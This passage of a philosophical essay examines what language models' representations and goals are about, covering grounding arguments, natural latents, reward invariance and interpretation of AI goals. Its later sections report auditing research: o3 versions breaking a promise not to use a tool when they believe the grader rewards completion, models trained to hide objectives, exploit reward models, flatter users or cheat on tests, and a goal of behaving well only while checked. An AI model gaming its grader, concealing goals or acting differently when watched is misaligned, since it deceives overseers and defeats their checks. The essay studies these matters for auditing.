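Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, thinks that agreement of this sort answers Bender and Koller's argument about the octopus. They also imagined a system that trains on English text and on a large pile of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and argued that it could not learn which words go with which pictures. Søgaard's reply runs roughly as follows:

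1. People use language to talk about a fairly stable world, so patterns of word use reflect the world's structure.
2. A language model's arrangement of words is therefore nearly isomorphic to the arrangement of things in perception.
3. If two arrangements are nearly isomorphic and not too symmetrical, a system can match them without labelled examples.
4. So a system can learn what words refer to from text alone.

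Søgaard illustrates this with a radio that contains a language model and a one-pixel camera. The radio learns from years of talk shows that "violet" and "purple" occur in similar contexts and "yellow" in different ones. Its arrangement of colour words comes to resemble the camera's arrangement of colours, and the radio can then match each word with a colour. As precedent, he cites systems that align the vocabularies of two languages without a dictionary, often with more than 85% accuracy.

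In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Søgaard and colleagues (2024) tested the second step with fourteen vision models and fourteen language models. For each of several thousand kinds of thing, they averaged a vision model's activations over many photographs and a language model's activations over Wikipedia sentences containing the word. They used 70% of these pairs to find the rotation that best mapped the vision model's averages onto the language model's, then tested it on the remaining 30%.

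In the best case, the correct word was among the 100 nearest of 79,059 candidates for 64.1% of the held-out pictures. It was among the ten nearest for about a third and came first for about one in twenty. When Li and colleagues shuffled the words' activations, the correct word was among the 100 nearest only about 0.1% of the time. Larger language models did better. So a good deal of structure carries over from pictures to words, but the fit is far from an isomorphism. The method relied on labelled pairs, so the result supports the second step of the argument but does not test the third.

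A more serious problem with the fourth step is that we give the matching procedure both domains. The radio pairs "violet" with a colour because it has a camera. Suppose we replace the camera with a microphone and play the radio a set of tones whose similarities match those of colours. The same procedure would pair "violet" with a tone, and the fit would be just as good. The procedure finds the best map between the two domains we supply, but it doesn't search for other domains or rule them out.

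Søgaard could reply that no set of tones has the same structure as colours, and that such a coincidence becomes less likely as we include more words. That is a good reply about unrelated domains, but the radio's arrangement would also be an excellent match for statistics about how often colour words occur together, since it was learned from them. If the best match determines what a word refers to, "violet" may refer to a pattern of word use.

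The argument works better as a claim about learning. A system with a good arrangement of words may need little or no instruction to connect them with what it sees. Bender and Koller denied this. But this concerns what the radio could do once it had a camera, and leaves open what its states were about before. The camera also supplies a causal link to colours, so the connection doesn't come from the text alone.

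### Why the models agree

Agreement among networks counts as evidence about the world only if it doesn't come from some other source they share. Similarly, two newspapers that print the same story give us more reason to believe it than one does, unless both copied it from the same news agency.

Two models trained on text can agree because they learned from the same pages, since developers draw on many of the same websites. If those pages all repeat a mistake about where a town is, the models will agree on the wrong location. Vec2vec's translator was trained on separate sets of passages, but this doesn't rule out shared text as an explanation, because the embedding models may still have learned from the same pages.

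Li and colleagues go too far when they argue that a vision model and a language model have no such source in common, so that "the only common source of bias is the world". Their vision models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people sorted into named categories. The highest-scoring models, the ResNets, had learned to predict those categories. Li and colleagues suggest that this gave them a weak bias towards human concepts, and they regard another family, MAE, as the best evidence because it learned without labels, by filling in missing parts of pictures. The MAE models scored lowest of the three families but still far above chance. However, even their training data depended on what people chose to photograph and which categories they chose to collect, and people tend to photograph and write about the same things.

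Human descriptions affect the results of Huh and colleagues in a similar way. CLIP, which was trained on captions, agreed with language models more than the other vision models did, and agreed less after further training to classify pictures. Longer and more detailed captions also increased the agreement between vision and language models. We would expect this if captions carry information about the world, but also if the models agree because they have learned which features people tend to describe and which they ignore.

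Shared design is a third explanation. In vec2vec's tests, the embedding models built on BERT hardly needed a translator. For the Wikipedia-based texts, the nearest vector was the right one at least 99% of the time without translation, probably because the models started from similar weights. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often design models to imitate human reasoning, and that methods suited to existing hardware are more likely to succeed. Both tendencies could make models more alike without making them more accurate.

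None of these explanations accounts for all the agreement. Shared weights can't explain why a vision model agrees with a language model, and shared labels can't explain agreement involving a model trained to fill in missing patches, because it uses no labels. The world therefore probably contributes a good part of the shared structure. This rules out some candidates for what the models represent, since a vision model and a language model can't have a pattern in how tokens are spelled in common.

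But two representations can share a structure because they have a common cause, and still represent different things. If boats can leave a shallow harbour only at high tide, a chart of the sea level and a log of departures will show almost the same pattern because both depend on the tide, even though one records the water and the other records boats. Similarly, a vision model's states might represent colours while a language model's states represent the use of colour words, and their structures might match because both depend on how things look.

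In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) reach a similar conclusion from Fodor's disjunction problem, the difficulty that the two cities called Sydney raised for causal accounts. If several things produce the same state, we need a reason to count any of those responses as a mistake. Comparing two models' tables of similarities can't give us that reason, because both models may confuse the same things in the same way. They recommend looking at downstream use instead.

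They also treat the results of Gröger and colleagues as a practical example of the disjunction problem, but those results seem to concern a different problem, agreement that arises by chance. Calibration removes chance agreement, whereas the disjunction problem would remain even if two models agreed perfectly and for good reasons.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one reasoner's hidden variable must have a counterpart in another's. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and make the same predictions about them. Each explains the connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂ by a latent variable, something they don't observe directly. Alice's latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

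- **Mediation:** once we know the latent, *X*₁ tells us nothing more about *X*₂.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out the latent from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

One of their examples is a container of gas that has settled to an even temperature. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated portions of the gas. The table applies the conditions to four possible latents, and all the answers are approximate.

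| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Temperature, plus the position of one molecule in the first portion | Yes | No |
| Whether the temperature is above 20 °C | No | Yes |
| Temperature on a scrambled scale, with a different number for each temperature | Yes | Yes |

By the theorem, Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. Naturalness is enough because fixing the value of Bob's latent also fixes Alice's. Once Bob's is fixed, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, by mediation, but Alice's latent can still be worked out from either one, with the same result. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies, so Alice's latent must be constant.

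Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, since *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given *X*₁. He could also use *X*₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so her latent must be a function of *X*₁ alone and also of *X*₂ alone. This is the redundancy condition, which is why naturalness is necessary.

If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other. Small failures of mediation or redundancy weaken the conclusion only slightly. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. The two results nearly always agree, and the theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

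This would give a reason to expect agreement, which measured similarity can't. It also gives "natural" a meaning that, unlike the one in reference magnetism, doesn't depend on the length of a definition. The conditions exclude the arbitrary extra molecule without requiring us to define temperature in terms of particles.

However, some pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either observable and accounts for everything that connects them. The theorem also applies only if Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observables, and it doesn't imply that a trained network will contain a state for the latent. Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to track natural latents because these are the most compact summary of what connects the observables, but they present this as an intuition rather than a proof.

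The theorem also doesn't settle what a latent represents. The scrambled scale passes both conditions, because they concern only which variables carry information about which others. More importantly, the choice of observables matters, and for a language model these are pieces of text. If two people independently describe the same flower, its colour might be a natural latent over the two descriptions, but so might their community's word for that colour. If the colour and the word always go together, each is a function of the other, and the theorem can't distinguish them. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

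### How models can share one indeterminacy

Let *g* map each state of one model to the matching state of another, and let *f* assign targets to the second model's states. Then *f* ∘ *g* assigns each of the first model's states the same target as its match. If *h* maps these targets to alternatives that fit equally well, then *h* ∘ *f* and *h* ∘ *f* ∘ *g* also assign the same target to matching states, so the models agree equally well under either interpretation.

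Suppose that two models each arrange the days of the week in a ring, and that only adjacency matters. Each model's states can be assigned to days in 14 ways, so there are 14 × 14 = 196 joint interpretations. If we match the two models' states by the words that produce them, and require matched states to stand for the same day, only 14 joint interpretations remain, because choosing an assignment for one model settles the other. This is the same number as for a single model. With three models, the same requirement reduces 2,744 joint interpretations to 14, and adding more models would never bring the number lower.

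An additional model helps only if it has its own tie-breaker. If violet light produces a certain state in a vision model, we have a causal reason to say that the state represents violet. Extending this to the matching state in a language model requires that matching states have the same target. We assumed this for the days, but the harbour example shows that it may not hold. To justify the extension for a particular language model, we would need evidence about that model, such as results from the test of rival targets that Iwan Williams suggested for capitals, applied to colours and colour words.

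## What an AI system's goals are about

A goal represents an outcome to bring about, not how things already are. It is hard to say which outcome a system's goal represents, because its behaviour can fit many reward functions and an internal goal state can fit many targets. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a 2022 experiment in which a game-playing agent earned rewards for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. In training, running right led to the coin, so the agent's behaviour fitted a reward for coins and a reward for moving right equally well. If we looked inside such an agent and found a state that steers it, we would still have to ask whether that state is about the coin or the right-hand end of the level.

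### Rewards that leave behaviour unchanged

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between situations by taking actions and receives a number, the reward, at each step. Its return is the sum of these rewards, with the reward after *t* steps multiplied by γ<sup>*t*</sup>. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

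Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that two kinds of change to the rewards preserve the optimal policies. We can multiply every reward by the same positive number. We can also add, for each move from situation *s* to situation *s′*, the amount

γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where Φ gives each situation any number we like, except that it is 0 wherever the task ends.

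Suppose a robot in a hall can go either to the kitchen or through the garden to the shed, and its task ends when it reaches the kitchen or the shed. Let γ be 0.5, and let Φ be 2 for the hall, 6 for the garden, and 0 for the kitchen and the shed.

| Move | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to kitchen | 4 | 4 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 = 2 |
| Hall to garden | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1 |
| Garden to shed | 10 | 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 6 = 4 |

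With the original rewards, the return is 4 for the kitchen and 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 for the shed. With the new ones, the returns are 2 and 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. Both fell by 2, the value of Φ for the hall, so the shed is still the better choice. The return falls by the same amount on every route, because each later value of Φ is added once and subtracted once. Yet the two sets of rewards suggest different motives, since going to the garden is worth nothing in itself in the original set but earns a small reward in the new one.

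Without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of change can make a different policy optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes keep the same policy optimal in one particular environment. Many more changes do so in that case, partly because an optimal policy doesn't show how bad the other options are. The robot would go to the shed whether the reward for the kitchen were 4.9 or −1,000.

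This ambiguity is harmless if we only want the best policy for the same environment, but it can matter when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to the kitchen or the garden with equal probability. A reward of 4 in both places has the same average as a reward of 8 in the kitchen and 0 in the garden, so both reward functions give the same best policy. If someone locks the kitchen and the action always leads to the garden, the first gives a reward of 4 and the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues proved that, wherever an action's consequences change, a reward function that was equivalent to the true one before the change can give that action any average reward. The proof relies on rewards that depend on where an action leads.

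### Wanting the opposite and planning badly

These results assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They described an agent by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy, *p*(*R*). Every planner has an opposite, −*p*, which treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Reversing both signs therefore changes nothing:

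(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*).

A robot that maximises *R* compares returns of 4 and 5 and chooses the shed, and so does a robot that minimises −*R*, which compares −4 and −5. We can say that the robot wants to reach the shed and plans perfectly, or that it wants to avoid the shed and plans as badly as possible. Watching it in more environments won't show which description is right, because both predict the same actions everywhere.

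We also can't simply prefer the simpler description. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the planner and the reward function, and reversing both signs adds very little to that length. Some descriptions are even simpler but uninformative, such as a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy, paired with a reward of 0 for everything. A believable description of a person would be longer because it would have to include the person's biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for short definitions counted against permuted readings of the railway, but here it favours the wrong explanations.

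An assistant that tried to help the agent but adopted −*R* by mistake would work against everything the agent wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

Philosophers call the general problem radical interpretation. Davidson asked how we could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour. Lewis allowed the interpreter to use every physical fact about the stranger. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) extends the project to AI systems, where the evidence can include weights, activations and training history. That evidence rules out some of the empty descriptions, since a network that compares the values of several routes before choosing one isn't ignoring its rewards. The sign is harder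 to settle, because we can flip the sign of an internal value, and of the weights applied to it, without changing the output. A value of −5 inside the robot might therefore be a strong attraction to the shed.

Chalmers discusses a principle that would settle the sign. Roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in a way that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. A robot that heads for the shed with correct beliefs about the route therefore wants to get there. The principle is sensible, but it is a normative assumption because anyone applying it has to assume that the system is fairly competent. When we interpret other people, we can also assume that they mostly want what we want. Someone auditing an AI system for unwanted goals can't assume this, because the audit is meant to find out whether it is true.

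### One goal state and two targets

Suppose a model drafts several answers to each question, an internal state gives each draft a score, and later layers choose the draft with the highest score. During training, evaluators always gave the most approval to the draft that would benefit the user most. The scores therefore put the drafts in the same order as both benefit and approval do. Benefit and approval are separate-domain alternatives, and their orders would differ if an evaluator preferred a pleasing mistake to a more beneficial answer.

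In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define this kind of ambiguity formally. Training is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. In one of their examples, a model learns from an engineer's feedback to label computer code as correct or faulty. The engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples but would miss subtler faults. The model could learn to report whether code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. They prove that if training has no tendency to favour some fully capable models over others, it may produce one that predicts the engineer. If the engineer makes mistakes in training, and the model can learn to predict them, every fully capable model predicts the engineer.

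Real training methods probably favour some goals over others. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, tested agents from over 100 training pipelines in over 250 unfamiliar environments each. Its method for predicting an agent's behaviour from its training pipeline fits the results well. An agent's training can therefore be evidence about which goal it will pursue. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers share a language in which every question refers to one definite variable, which sets aside the problem of what the model's own states refer to.

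The tie-breakers from earlier sections do little to settle whether the scores are about benefit or approval. A causal account has particular difficulty with goals, because an outcome that hasn't happened can't have caused the state that aims at it. Past benefits and approvals did shape the scores, but the benefits did so only through the approvals. As with London and the writing about London, we can't tell from the causal chain alone which of the two the scores are about.

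How the scores were used in training does not settle whether the goal is about approval or helpfulness, and the same dispute arose for raters and capitals. The model's reward depended on approval, but the evaluators may have approved of answers because they were helpful. Even if we knew what training had selected the scores for, the goal might be about something else. Evolution favoured a taste for sugar because sugar helped our ancestors survive, but a child who asks for a sweet wants the sweet rather than survival.

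Naturalness counts against a goal such as benefiting users on weekdays and pleasing dentists at weekends. It doesn't help us choose between benefit and approval, because both appear in ordinary explanations of what people do. It could also mislead an auditor into dismissing a goal such as "benefit the user while someone is checking, and do something else otherwise", which looks arbitrary but might be a simple strategy for a model that can tell the difference.

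If models all had the same evaluators, agreement among them doesn't help show whether they aim at approval. If their evaluators had different blind spots, and the models still agreed on questions where those evaluators would disagree, the models would be less likely to be aiming at approval.

We could also look for cases where benefit and approval differ, and check which of them the scores match. But a model that aims at benefit might still choose what the evaluators approve of, because it has learned their mistakes. Suppose the evaluators wrongly believe that small firms can deduct a certain expense from their taxes. A model that recommends the deduction might be aiming at approval, or it might be aiming at benefit and have learned the same false tax rule. To tell these apart, we need to find out what the model represents as true, as well as which draft it chooses.

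### Which differences an auditor has to settle

An auditor wants to know which outcomes a model would bring about, so some differences between readings of its goal may not matter. Suppose the goal is to benefit the user, and we reinterpret it by giving each thing a stand-in. The model's state for the user now refers to the user's stand-in, the Eiffel Tower, and its state for benefiting applies to the stand-ins of things that benefit. If we call this new property "benefits\*" and reinterpret the goal this way in every possible outcome, as Putnam did with "cat\*" and "mat\*", the Eiffel Tower benefits\* exactly when the user benefits. The same outcomes satisfy both readings, so an auditor has no reason to choose between them.

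I think relabelled alternatives are harmless to an auditor under these conditions, but only if the relabelling covers the whole goal and every possible outcome. If we replace "the user" with "the evaluator" and leave "benefits" unchanged, we get a different goal, which is to benefit the evaluator. If we define the goal by listing the good outcomes from training, it will fit the training perfectly but won't count any new outcome as good.

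Alternative interpretations produced by a symmetry can be dangerous. Suppose a model negotiates for one of two firms whose positions are mirror images. Swapping the firms preserves every relation between them, but it turns the goal of getting the better deal for one firm into the goal of getting it for the other.

| Alternative reading of the goal | Do the same outcomes satisfy it? | Does it predict the same actions? |
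|---|---|---|
| Relabelled in every possible outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Relabelled with a fixed list of outcomes | Only in training | Only in training |
| Symmetry, with the two firms exchanged | No | No |
| Separate domain, with approval instead of benefit | Only while they agree | Only while they agree |
| Opposite reward with the opposite planner | No | Yes |

The opposite reward with the opposite planner predicts the same behavior, so an auditor who only needs to predict the model can ignore that alternative, but someone who wants to satisfy the model's goals can't ignore it.

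### Setting the grader against the developer

Højmark and colleagues varied a model's beliefs to see how this affected its choices. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader that scores the model's work in training rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership demands finishing the task by any means. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and the leadership demands, not how any model behaves, so the copies have no example to imitate.

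Both copies then attempted a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
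|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. The researchers also tested coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. Over the training run, the grader's influence grew relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, while the balance among those three changed comparatively little.

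The researchers had to give the two authorities opposite preferences. In an earlier version, they changed beliefs about only one authority at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership then adopted a coding style that EU law supposedly required, because it inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law. As with the tax deduction, a change in belief looked like a difference in goals. With opposite preferences, the method mostly identified which authority the researchers had trained each of three test models to please. But the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

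This is strong evidence about whether o3's behaviour served the grader or the developer. The method follows the same plan as Iwan Williams's proposed test for capitals, but it compares only the authorities that the researchers included. It also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding changes to its weights. And it assumes that "the grader" in the documents matches the model's own concept of whatever scores it. Højmark and colleagues defend this assumption by calling graders, users and developers natural abstractions that any capable model has strong reason to represent, so their argument relies partly on naturalness.

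The experiment measures behaviour and doesn't locate a goal inside the model. Højmark and colleagues also describe a result from Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5. Steering activations against a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which is causal evidence that the model uses such a representation. But a model could use information about its grader without having the grader's approval as its goal, just as a student can study the marking scheme to learn the subject.

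### Auditing a model with a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked other researchers to find it. They trained the model on invented documents about the preferences of reward models, which are networks that score answers during training. The model learned to exploit those preferences, and further training taught it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

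People can't play such a game again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, expressing scepticism about AI regulation or encouraging users to become emotionally attached. The investigator could chat with a model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses. Another language model judged whether any of the guesses matched the hidden behaviour.

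With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write varied texts for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models, but the best prompting tools did better overall. Sometimes the investigator failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool found internal features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

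Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. *Would this change your answer?*, another 2026 paper, points out that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with those that arise naturally.

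Even a correct guess about a model's behaviour may not identify the goal behind it. One of the 14 behaviours is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. A model could show this preference because it aims at what is good for Russia, or because it aims to agree with Russian officials. The guess "secretly favours Russia" would probably count as correct either way, but the two goals would conflict if officials adopted a policy that was bad for the country. Asking the researchers what they planted wouldn't settle which goal the model has, because more than one goal could produce the behaviour they trained.

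The objective in the experiment by Marks and colleagues is somewhat better defined. Teaching the model new claims about what reward models prefer was enough to change its behaviour, which suggests that it was acting on its beliefs about reward models and not just following a list of habits. An auditor could test the preference for Russia similarly, by giving two copies of the model opposite beliefs about whether an official policy serves Russia's interests.

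### A log of goals

Chalmers proposes a more ambitious approach called propositional interpretability, which aims to identify a system's attitudes to whole propositions. It isn't enough to find which concepts are active, because the concept of an earthquake could be part of a belief that one has happened or a goal of causing one. Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's goals and judgements as they occur. For the model that scores drafts, there are two candidate logs:

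| Entry | If the goal is benefit | If the goal is approval |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The user benefits | The evaluator approves |
| Judgement | Draft 2 would benefit the user most | The evaluator would approve of draft 2 most |
| Action | Send draft 2 | Send draft 2 |

Current methods can't reliably identify the correct log. Researchers can train a probe to find the pieces on a game board because they know where the pieces are, but they have no independent record of a model's goals, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probing to goals without one. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences, and this reasoning would be an ideal log if it were accurate. But it often misstates why a model gave its answer, and it probably leaves out important beliefs and goals.

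Whether the log should distinguish relabelled goals depends on what propositions are. If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, "the user benefits" and its relabelled version are the same entry. If propositions consist of concepts, the two may be different entries, but an auditor could still ignore the difference.

The log may also need information from outside the system. As with the villages and barrels, two identical networks could have different targets because their histories differ. Chalmers suggests including facts about the environment, or recording only narrow content, which depends on nothing outside the system. Narrow content might be enough for many audits, since "whatever helps the person asking" and "whatever earns the highest score" are different goals even if we don't know who is asking or who awards the score.

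All of this assumes that the system has goals. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models have robust internal representations, but they leave open whether the models have desires. Nearly every theory of desire also requires dispositions to act, so they ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. A model's apparent goals may vary with the task. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might reason about graders when coding but not in ordinary conversation, in which case there may be no single goal for an auditor to find.

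Chalmers avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds by using "goal" in a sense that doesn't require a mind. Even a thermostat has a goal in this sense, but we still have to ask what the goal is about. If we hold an ice pack against the sensor of a thermostat set to 20 °C, the heating comes on even in a warm room. That is a mistake if the goal is to keep the room at 20 °C, but not if it is to keep the sensor at 20 °C.
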